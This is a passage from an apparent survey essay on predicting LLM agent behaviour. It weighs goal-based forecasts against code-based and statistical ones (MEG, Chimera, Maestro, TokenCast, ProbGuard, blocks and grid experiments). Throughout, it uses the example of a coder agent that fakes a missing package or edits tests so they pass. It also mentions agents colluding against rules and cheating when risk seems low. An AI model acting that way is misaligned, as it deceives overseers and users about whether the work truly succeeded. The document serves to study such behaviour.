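In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, the four Claude models reported being stuck in 17 of 32 runs. A forecast that uses only the job has to be the same for all four models, so its average score can't be better than about −1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Using each model's own rate of reporting raises the average to −0.54 bits. This overstates how much a model's known habits help, because the rates come from the same runs they predict and there are only eight runs per model. But it suggests that knowing which model is running can improve the average score by almost half a bit when knowing the job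 alone doesn't help.

Bits measure how accurate a forecast is, but not how much work it took. The statistician's 0.36 bits may have taken days of test runs, while the goal-based forecast took a moment's thought. Like Dennett's two gamblers, a developer has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra work.

### Absent goals, vague goals and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to MEG by altering the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. The same is true of a stone, which cannot move, and of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. In each case, random behaviour is indistinguishable from the best behaviour, so the definition seems to count a system as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

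MacDermott and colleagues answer that if every policy attains the same average utility, the least committed policy chooses actions at random, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone. They add that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and behaviour in a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether an agent wants cheese.

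The objection has more force when the system is mistaken about its situation. Suppose the coder tries one package server after another, and none of them has the package. Nothing it does can get the package, so its score for that goal is zero. Yet anyone who reads the transcript can predict that it will try the next server, because it seems to believe that the package might be there. The score misses this because MEG depends on what actions actually achieve rather than on what the coder thinks they might achieve. One remedy is to include runs in which some server does have the package, so that searching sometimes succeeds. Another is to judge behaviour by the agent's own beliefs, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think that measures that account for an agent's capabilities might handle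 the cases of the stone and the black hole.

Their next objection is that it is unclear how precisely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or any cheese? Would it still go to the cheese if it couldn't eat it until tomorrow? Is a tennis player trying to win, or to win by a certain margin? One can always add another condition to a goal, and there seems to be no general way to tell whether that condition is part of the system's goal.

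No formula can answer this from behaviour in which the condition never varies. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the investigator chooses the outcomes their measure works on, and so can include "the package is genuine" among them and withhold the real package, as Matter did. This settles one condition at a time. That is often enough for a forecaster, who needs to know only about the conditions that could change what the pipeline does next.

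The third objection concerns a case with two mice, which both smell the cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. When each decision depends on the other, the diagram of causes contains a loop, and the usual calculation no longer works. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and a bluff depends on what the second expects the first to think. Game theory has methods for this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

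An investigator can avoid the loop by treating the other agents' behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. This is reasonable for the bug-fixing pipeline, where the planner finishes before the coder starts. It is less safe when agents run at the same time and adapt to one another, because a goal fitted to an agent's behaviour with one set of partners may be a poor predictor of its behaviour with another.

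Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a score measures how well the system fits the investigator's model of it. The researchers they criticise already accept much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. But once the goal, the options and the baseline are fixed, the score is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that such measures can be useful if people are open about the assumptions.

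Rajcic and Søgaard are just as doubtful about looking for goals inside a model. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose measuring goal-directedness by comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, such as optimising for a random reward and choosing actions at random. For language models, they trained a classifier to tell from internal activity whether the training signal had come from every token (roughly, every word) or only from one or ten random tokens in each text. The classifier still worked on a different set of maths problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, but did no better than chance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first experiment used activity and the second used raw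 weights. Neither helps much in predicting pipelines. For example, recognising how often a model received feedback doesn't show what it will do when a package is missing.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we couldn't work out a system's goal even if we observed its behaviour in every possible situation. The paper is about machines that try to learn what humans want, but the proof applies to any system. It splits behaviour into a reward function, which says what the system wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the system's skill, biases and mistakes. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward.

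Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such tricks if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be: that the system wants nothing, that it wants at each moment to do exactly what it does, and that it wants to avoid doing exactly that but always chooses the worst option by its own standards. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also gives one that fits equally well and is about as simple. Sensible explanations of human behaviour are probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because they have to specify every bias and how strong it is.

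There are therefore at least three explanations for a coder that fakes a package. It wants the tests to pass and is good at achieving that. It wants working software and is bad at telling a fake from the real thing. Or it wants the tests to fail and is very bad at making them fail. People dismiss the last explanation at once because of an assumption about rationality, not because of anything in the transcript. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Dennett's forecaster makes one by treating the system as rational until it shows otherwise. Orseau and colleagues make one by assuming that agents usually choose the best action, and MacDermott and colleagues make one by describing competence with a single number, β. Their measure still doesn't distinguish an explanation from its reverse, so the mouse that flees the cheese gets the maximum score.

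It matters to a forecaster which explanation is right, even if all of them fit the same behaviour. In the theorem, the observer already knows what the system does in every situation and has nothing left to predict. A developer knows only some runs, and the explanations lead to different predictions about new ones. Suppose the developer replaces the model with a more capable one that has the same goal. The new coder will write better fakes if the goal was to get the tests to pass, but will stop faking if the goal was working software and the old coder was careless.

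*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes much more generous assumptions. It assumes that the observer knows the goal and that the system always takes the action it expects to serve that goal best. It also assumes that the system's expectations are exactly right in the environment where the observer has watched it. Even so, the system's choice in a new environment may be impossible to predict.

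Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half. Across all patients, B works for 60% and A for 40%. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Patients who reach level 1 naturally may differ in other ways from those the drug puts there, so B may not be the better choice for the new group. The paper gives two models of how the treatments work, both of which fit the existing data perfectly. In one, B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. In the other, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

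They also calculate how much the data rule out. The AI may expect B's success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but nobody knows what, the range widens to the maximum, 100 points either way, and no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. The range narrows if the observer watches the AI in several environments and widens if the observer is unsure of its goal. If the AI pursues something that is only correlated with the patient's recovery, the observer can make a forecast only by knowing how strong the correlation is.

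A forecaster who knows that the coder wants a working fix is in a similar position. Ordinary bug reports show what the coder does when packages are available, but not whether it thinks a home-made replacement would work just as well. That belief may determine what it does when the real package is missing. To learn what the coder believes, the forecaster needs runs with different things missing rather than more runs of the same kind.

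For language models, both the goals and the beliefs are usually in doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and points out that an observer who has only the actions is missing the other two. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If someone says they left their keycard at home, it rarely matters whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The ambiguity about the home-made package matters because the different interpretations lead to different actions.

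### Every system has some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe mathematically which systems can be treated as agents. They ascribe to a system both a goal and a picture of the world it is acting in, which need not resemble the real one. An ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of reaching the goal in that imagined world. Every system has at least one permissible ascription, so every system can be treated as an agent. For any system that doesn't act at random, there is even an ascription that makes its behaviour the only best choice, because in the imagined world any other action would make the goal impossible to reach.

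They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". An observer can't identify agents by testing whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. The technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), says the work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt.

Another of their examples shows how easily an observer can mistake the effect of an agent's goal for the effect of its beliefs. An agent needs to succeed only once. After its first step, there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and is in a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not yet succeeded and is in a different place, where it needs action B. The agent can't tell where it is, so its best choice is B, since A can only add a success that it doesn't need. An observer who thinks the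 agent wants as many successes as possible will conclude from this choice that it believes it is in the place where B is needed, although the chance that it is there is only 10%.

Orseau and colleagues can accept all of this, because their test compares how well the two kinds of description predict, and it works even when both are possible. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which ascriptions are better. They also doubt that it is ever useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does. Like Dennett's dot-by-dot list, that ascription repeats every detail of the behaviour, so it is no shorter than a full description of what the system does.

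Ascribing a sensible goal to a system can make its behaviour much easier to predict, but only for someone with limited time. A program that contains a goal and a planner can work out the system's behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour alone can never be much longer than that one. Orseau and colleagues note that if their test counts only description length, calling something an agent can shorten its description by only a fixed amount, however complicated the system is. They therefore consider a version that also counts computing time. McGregor and colleagues likewise suspect that limits on thinking will explain why some ascriptions are better than others, though they mean the system's limits, not the predictor's.

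## What code and prompts predict well

Companies that run agent pipelines have to forecast every day how long each job will take and how much it will cost. They use the time forecasts to schedule jobs on hardware that many users share. Engineers have built several systems that make these forecasts without ascribing goals to the pipelines.

The easiest predictions come from the code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that delegates planning to a helper agent. The helper has only tools for reading, so we can predict that it won't edit the project's code, whichever model it uses. In an earlier version, the main agent switched a planning mode on and off by calling tools. It sometimes failed to switch the mode off and then couldn't change any files until a person intervened. Predicting this failure required knowing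 how the model tended to behave, and Bui's redesign made the prediction unnecessary.

OpenDev's code also determines when its agent loses information. It starts hiding old tool results when the conversation fills 80% of the model's maximum input, and at 99% it has a model summarise the conversation. As with Ark, these thresholds help a forecaster tell when the agent may have lost the contents of a file.

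### How much work is left

A language model writes one token at a time, so the length of its output largely determines how long a call takes. If a long job is at the front of the queue, many short ones have to wait. Ni, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, reduce the waiting by running the workflow with the least predicted work first. Their workflows consist of one to four model calls, and before each call the system predicts how many tokens the rest of the workflow will produce. It uses four kinds of information:

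- the number of tokens in the prompts
- the workflow and the current stage
- the name of the model
- a compressed count of the words and word pairs in the user's prompt

The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to past runs. It predicts the median length because a few runs are extremely long. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 447 tokens on programming problems, with a standard deviation of 1,276.

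Running the shortest call first cut waiting time by 26–48% compared with first come, first served. Running the shortest remaining workflow first cut it by a further 15–34%. The complete system, which also chooses a model for each workflow, finished workflows 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as competing systems. Ni and colleagues then replaced the predicted lengths with the true ones. For one pair of models this made almost no difference, so the predictions were accurate enough for scheduling. For another pair, using the true lengths reduced delays further, especially when the scheduler had little room to trade speed for quality.

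*Maestro* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of such forecasts using 144,524 model calls from nine applications. Maestro first estimates the probability that the model will call a tool, because requests for tools are usually short and answers to users are long. If the stage has no tools, it sets this probability to zero. It then predicts the output's length from this probability, the agent's role, its position in the workflow, the number of times it has run, the available tools and a numerical summary of the input text.

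On recent calls that Wang and colleagues held out of training, Maestro was right 90% of the time about whether the model would call a tool. Its average log score was about −0.35 bits, compared with −1 for a coin toss. Its length forecasts were off by 165 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a forecast from prompt length alone. They explained 78% of the variance in length, and still explained 71% when Wang and colleagues removed the summary of the text. Maestro can therefore predict most of what it does about length from the agent's place in the pipeline, without using the text of the task. The test calls came from the same application templates as the training calls, so this accuracy applies to familiar pipelines with new inputs.

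In a simulation of a heavily loaded cluster, Maestro met 73.6% of deadlines, while a scheduler that put the most urgent deadline first met 50.0%. Wang and colleagues call the first step of the forecast "tool-calling intent", but the classifier would make the same predictions under another name, so the word "intent" helps with prediction no more than ascribing beliefs to Shoham's light switch does.

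Token use is harder to forecast when the agent decides how many calls to make. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many agents resend the whole conversation with every call. It describes a stretch of work by the number of calls, n, the tokens added to the conversation, g, and a remainder, b. If the conversation is L tokens long at the start, the stretch uses n × L + b tokens. When stretch B follows stretch A, the growth during A adds n_B × g_A tokens to B's total. For example, if the coder's first few calls add 4,000 tokens to the conversation and five more calls follow, those five use an extra 20,000 tokens, whatever the coder does in them. This follows from the design of the harness, so it would hold for Codex until it condenses its record, but not for Ark, which doesn't resend its whole history.

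Estimates of the number of further calls and the growth of the conversation still have to come from past runs. Ouyang and colleagues tested their method, TokenCast, on records of 240 tasks and six models, and compared it each time with the best of four other methods. Its error was 2.2% larger on average before a run began, but 27.8% smaller once some calls had finished. For GPT-5.4 on a set of software repairs, its average error fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 during the run. One of the other methods asks the agent to inspect the task and estimate its own token use. Before the start, the ranges that the agent expected to contain the true total 90% of the time did so only 53% of the time, compared with 82% for TokenCast's ranges.

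One of TokenCast's most useful inputs during a run was the number of items left on the agent's plan. Using this input comes close to taking the intentional stance, because unfinished items predict future costs only if the agent tends to do what it has planned. But TokenCast relies only on the correlation, which would be just as useful if nobody could explain it.

In a replay of recorded runs, a stopping rule based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget and let just as many runs reach their recorded end, whether or not they had solved the task. On unfamiliar kinds of task, however, TokenCast's error during a run was 47% larger than that of the agent's own estimates, and became 15% smaller only after Ouyang and colleagues added 20 tasks of the new kind to the training data.

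### Single runs and averages

In *SCEPSY*, White, Wagenländer and colleagues (2026) don't try to forecast single runs, which can vary widely. In one of their workflows, a generator model proposes partial solutions to a problem, a verifier model scores them, and the cycle repeats. Some requests took 9 seconds and others 264, and the number of generator calls ranged from 24 to 844. The generator's share of the models' total running time varied much less, from 40% to 88% over 91 requests, with a median of 64%. In a coding agent that can start helpers on a smaller model, the main model's share was above 80% in all but one of 62 requests.

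The code explains why the shares are fairly stable. A verifier call follows every generator call, so a request that needs many of one also needs many of the other. To find the system's request limit, White and colleagues divide the number of calls each model can serve per second by the average number a request needs, and take the lowest result. Suppose the hardware can serve 90 generator calls and 48 verifier calls a second, and an average request needs nine generator calls and six verifier calls. The generator could handle ten requests a second but the verifier only eight, so the limit is eight. By using this calculation to allocate hardware, SCEPSY handled up to 2.5 times as many requests as a standard system that adds capacity when queues form.

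The bug-fixing pipeline has the same structure. It runs the tests once after each of the coder's attempts, so the number of test runs equals the number of attempts, however hard the bug is. Nobody can tell from the code whether a particular bug will take one attempt or six, but if the bugs stay similar, last month's average is a good guide to next month's bill. The design stance therefore works well for quantities that the code links and for averages over many runs, though the averages have to be measured again when the design changes. In White and colleagues' workflow, for example, changing how many solutions the generator pursues at once changes how often a request calls each model.

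Goal-based predictions are coarse in a different way. "It will look for the package somewhere else" predicts what the coder will do in one particular run, but not the cost or the exact commands. An operator needs that kind of prediction to decide whether to leave the coder unattended tonight, but not to buy hardware.

### Learning where a run is heading

Past runs can also help to predict trouble. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method works like this:

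1. An expert chooses some yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
2. The system counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. Transitions that are possible but never happened get a small probability too.
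3. From these probabilities, the system calculates the chance that a run in its current state will never reach an unsafe one.
4. If the chance falls below a threshold, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The resulting model is called a Markov chain. The same calculation works for the bug-fixing pipeline. Suppose past runs show that each attempt produces a real fix 30% of the time, an edit to the tests 10% of the time, and another failure the rest of the time. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the coder eventually edits the tests is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. The program's limit of six attempts lowers this only to about 24%.

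The calculation assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If a coder that has failed five times is more likely to edit the tests than one that has failed once, the result is wrong unless the state includes the number of failures. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this assumption as a main threat to their results.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59% of tasks. When the system stopped every run whose chance of staying safe was below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10%. When it warned the agent instead, 14% of runs were unsafe and 48% of tasks were completed. In a driving simulator, the most lenient threshold raised no false alarms and gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation, though in one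 scenario it gave only 0.01 seconds. The strictest threshold gave up to 38.7 seconds but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The team used 30 past runs per task or scenario, but a statistical guarantee of accuracy would have required at least 185.

It is debatable whether this is the design stance, since a Markov chain contains only states and frequencies, not what the parts are for. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used the same method for the driving system, which contains no language model, and one could also fit such a chain to the weather, which nobody designed. This suggests that statistical prediction is a separate kind of prediction that doesn't depend on a purpose or goal.

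On the other hand, the frequencies record how one design behaves, and they may become inaccurate if someone changes the model or the prompt. Engineers also choose the inputs by looking at the design, as Maestro's use of roles and tools shows. Dennett's gardener can likewise predict that pruning will make foliage denser without knowing why it does.

It is reasonable to count frequencies learned from past runs among the model's known habits, and so as part of the design stance, but they cover less than the code does. Anyone who reads the bug-fixing program knows that it reports to a human after the sixth failure, even if no run has ever failed six times and past runs therefore give no information about that case. However we classify the frequencies, a prediction based on a goal still has to beat the statistical forecast.

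### Failures that follow from the design

Some failures also follow from how a pipeline is put together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. They derived the types from 150 runs, with close agreement between human annotators, and compiled a dataset of more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. The types form three groups: faults in the system's design, such as an agent that doesn't stop when it should; misalignment between agents, such as one that ignores another's input; and poor checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to a pipeline's specifications for each agent, its hand-offs between agents, and its criteria for deciding that the work is complete.

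Reid and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of failures in such systems come from miscoordination between agents. They see free-text hand-offs as a major risk and recommend a fixed format. In the bug-fixing pipeline, the planner hands its plan to the coder as free text. If the plan had a field for file names, the program could reject any plan that lists a nonexistent file.

If failures follow from the design, we should be able to predict them before the first run. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that this "appears feasible", at least for broad types of failure. When agents criticised one another's answers, a correct minority view could disappear. When they worked in a fixed sequence, later agents could turn weak evidence from earlier ones into a confident answer. By the same reasoning, a mistaken plan should be a typical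 cause of failure in the bug-fixing pipeline, because the coder can't send it back. But these conclusions rest on a few examples explained after the fact, and explaining a failure is much easier than predicting one.

There is better evidence that changing the design changes which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private record. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in these systems because they require a shared process. Other failures occur instead, such as agents colluding against the system's rules.

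One can also recognise a familiar kind of failure without knowing how likely it is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers its classification of failures as a basis for early warnings, but the classification was built from runs that ended in a wrong answer. To measure how well a warning sign predicts failure, one would also have to count how often it appears in runs that end in a correct answer.

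### What the code leaves open

Even when the order of an agent's steps is predictable, their content may not be. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. The similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs to them. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

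Most of this variation was harmless. An agent might look up "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next. Varying inputs did not predict failure, but varying sequences did. The agents got 90% of runs right where the sequence was most consistent and 61% elsewhere. The inputs varied most when the request was vague, which is also when the code and the prompt are least useful to a forecaster.

Even a complete record of a run up to its last step may not determine the result. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that diagnose simulated patients. The experimenters kept everything before the final diagnosis and had the model write the diagnosis ten more times. The result was usually the same, but with weaker models it was close to a coin toss in a substantial minority of runs.

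Developers can partly predict the content of a model's output from the probabilities the model assigns to it. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to calculate how likely each combination of model and harness is to choose the recorded actions, without running it on the task. Across 100 models, these probabilities helped predict performance and showed which models behave alike. But the method can only score recorded actions. To find out how likely a new coder is to fake a missing package, developers first have to think of that possibility and supply an example.

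Forecasts of length and cost don't help with this either. When the package is missing, a system like Maestro could correctly predict that the coder will call a tool, and one like TokenCast could correctly raise its cost estimate. But a command that searches another server can be as short as one that writes a small fake package, so both forecasts could be right whichever the coder chooses.

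## Experiments on agents given a known goal

When a goal-based prediction fails, the forecaster can always say that the agent wanted something else. Experimenters can rule out this excuse by choosing the agent's goal. They then know what a rational agent would do and can count how often the real agent does it.

### Crossing a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing the walls, the agent's position and the goal. They prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time (up, down, left or right). The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from fully open to mazes with a single route to the goal. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density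 and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They used a search algorithm to find which moves lay on a shortest path.

A forecaster who relies on the goal predicts that every move will lead towards it. This prediction was right for every move on open grids, 94.5% of moves at the lowest density of walls, and 66.6% in the mazes. Accuracy also fell as the grids got larger, from 97.3% on the smallest to 78.7% on the largest. Knowing the goal helped a lot even in the mazes, where only one of the four directions leads towards it and a random guess would be right 25% of the time. But the forecaster also has to know how skilled the agent is, and be less confident as the grids get harder.

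An agent that habitually moved right and down would also look goal-directed if the goal usually lay in that direction. To check for this, the team reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, but an agent with a fixed habit would make more mistakes on some of the altered grids. In 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's accuracy or its success in reaching the goal.

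The forecast was less accurate when the grid contained a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch the key first, which it did in all 100 runs. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still collected it in 17% of runs. The goal still predicted nearly all of the agent's moves, since only about 3% were non-optimal, but 75% of those non-optimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, although the goal gave it no reason to prefer either route.

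The researchers suspect that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress. The prompt is another possible explanation, because for these grids it included an instruction, marked as important, that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A forecaster who had read that instruction might have expected a few wasted trips. Deleting it from the prompt for grids without doors would help show whether the prompt or the training was responsible, but the team reports no such test.

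In early trials the team also hid the parts of the map the agent had not yet come near, and the agent retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for running into walls. The prompt contained a full history of the run, so by Dennett's rule a forecaster should have credited both agents with knowing where the dead ends were. But their reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current square. So besides checking that the harness supplies a piece of information, as with Ark, the forecaster has to know whether the model will use it.

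### What the agent believed

An agent that takes a wrong turn may still be trying to reach the goal but be mistaken about where things are. To investigate this, the team trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). The better of two probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and, on average, placed both the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The team then worked out the best moves on the imperfect map this probe produced.

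On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. The figure may overstate that share because, with only four possible moves, a move that is wrong on the real grid will often be right on an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87% against 82.5%.

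It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found. The team replaced some of the activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer changed the agent's move in none of 456 runs. The move changed only when the team replaced them at every layer.

Another probe was used to predict the agent's future moves directly. It predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model had reasoned about the grid and in 66.5% afterwards. At best, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is a design-based prediction, but it requires access to the model's internals and thousands of recorded runs. In the mazes, where the shortest path leaves only one choice, someone who knew only the map and the goal could predict the next move about as often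 as the probe did.

### Unable or unwilling

The errors in the mazes could mean that the agent couldn't find the path or that it didn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its abilities for the goal it has been given:

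goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well. A score of 0 means it does no better than an agent acting at random.

Their tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. There are four main tasks:

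- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them
- given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible
- do the same and then build the towers step by step, while the program changes 20% of the actions at random and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia
- build two equal towers without knowing the heights in advance

To measure a model's capabilities, the researchers test it on each part of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by an agent that makes errors of the same size but otherwise always picks the best blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible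 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, though the method still applies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers as a standalone task, but they did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their scores were lower. The other three models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Several models scored about 1 when they only had to divide up blocks of known height. None clearly reached that score on the two tasks that required measuring, although the top two came close.

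The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task, and the longer conversation didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what it was capable of.

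The score doesn't show why a model holds back, so it can't establish that the model is lazy. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals very effectively. Using the score also means assuming that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always did, though for most tasks only after a hint in the prompt.

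If a model's score is stable, a forecaster can rearrange the formula to predict the model's performance on a new task. If random choices would earn 40 points and full use of its abilities would earn 80, a model with a score of 0.75 should earn about 70. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait, which makes it useful to someone taking the design stance. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing such a trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

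The same method would help with the bug-fixing pipeline. One explanation for a fake package is that the coder's goal is working software, but it can't tell a home-made substitute from the real thing. A developer could show the same model a real package and a fake one and ask which is which. If the model can tell them apart when that is its only task, inability is a poor explanation for why it writes a fake package during a repair.

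### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask what kind of failure is more common. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error over a set of tasks. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

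For coding tasks, the result is a list with a 1 for each test that passed and a 0 for each that failed, and the target is a list of ones. Suppose a coder attempts the same repair ten times. One test fails every time, so its average is 0, its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. Another fails in five of the ten attempts, so its average is 0.5, and its squared bias and variance are both 0.25. Together, these tests give an error-incoherence of 0.25/1.5, or 17%. For a single test, error-incoherence is the share of runs that pass, if at least one run fails. If a test fails in one run out of ten, 90% of the error therefore counts as inconsistent, whatever caused the failure.

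Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 runs each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

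Errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same task, splitting the runs for each science question and each repair at the median length. The longer runs were noticeably less consistent, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because an early problem might make a run both longer and more erratic.

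Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The team also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function, so they knew exactly what the goal was. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which means their aim at the minimum improved faster than their consistency in moving towards it.

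Assuming a goal helps predict an agent's errors when those errors are consistent. If a coder fakes the package in all 16 runs, a forecaster who assumes it wants the tests to pass can predict what it will do in the seventeenth, and perhaps also what it will do when a different package is missing. If the errors point in a different direction each time, no single goal predicts them, and the forecaster can do little better than state how often each one occurs. Even consistent errors don't always reflect a goal, though. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief rather than a desire to be wrong.

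Inconsistent errors can sometimes be predictable. An agent that cheats only when it judges the risk to be low might cheat in one run out of ten. Most of that error would count as inconsistent, but someone who knew what signs of risk the agent looked for might predict it well. Measured inconsistency also depends on which outcome is measured. Agents can reach the same result by very different methods, so measuring their methods can show inconsistency even when their results are consistent.

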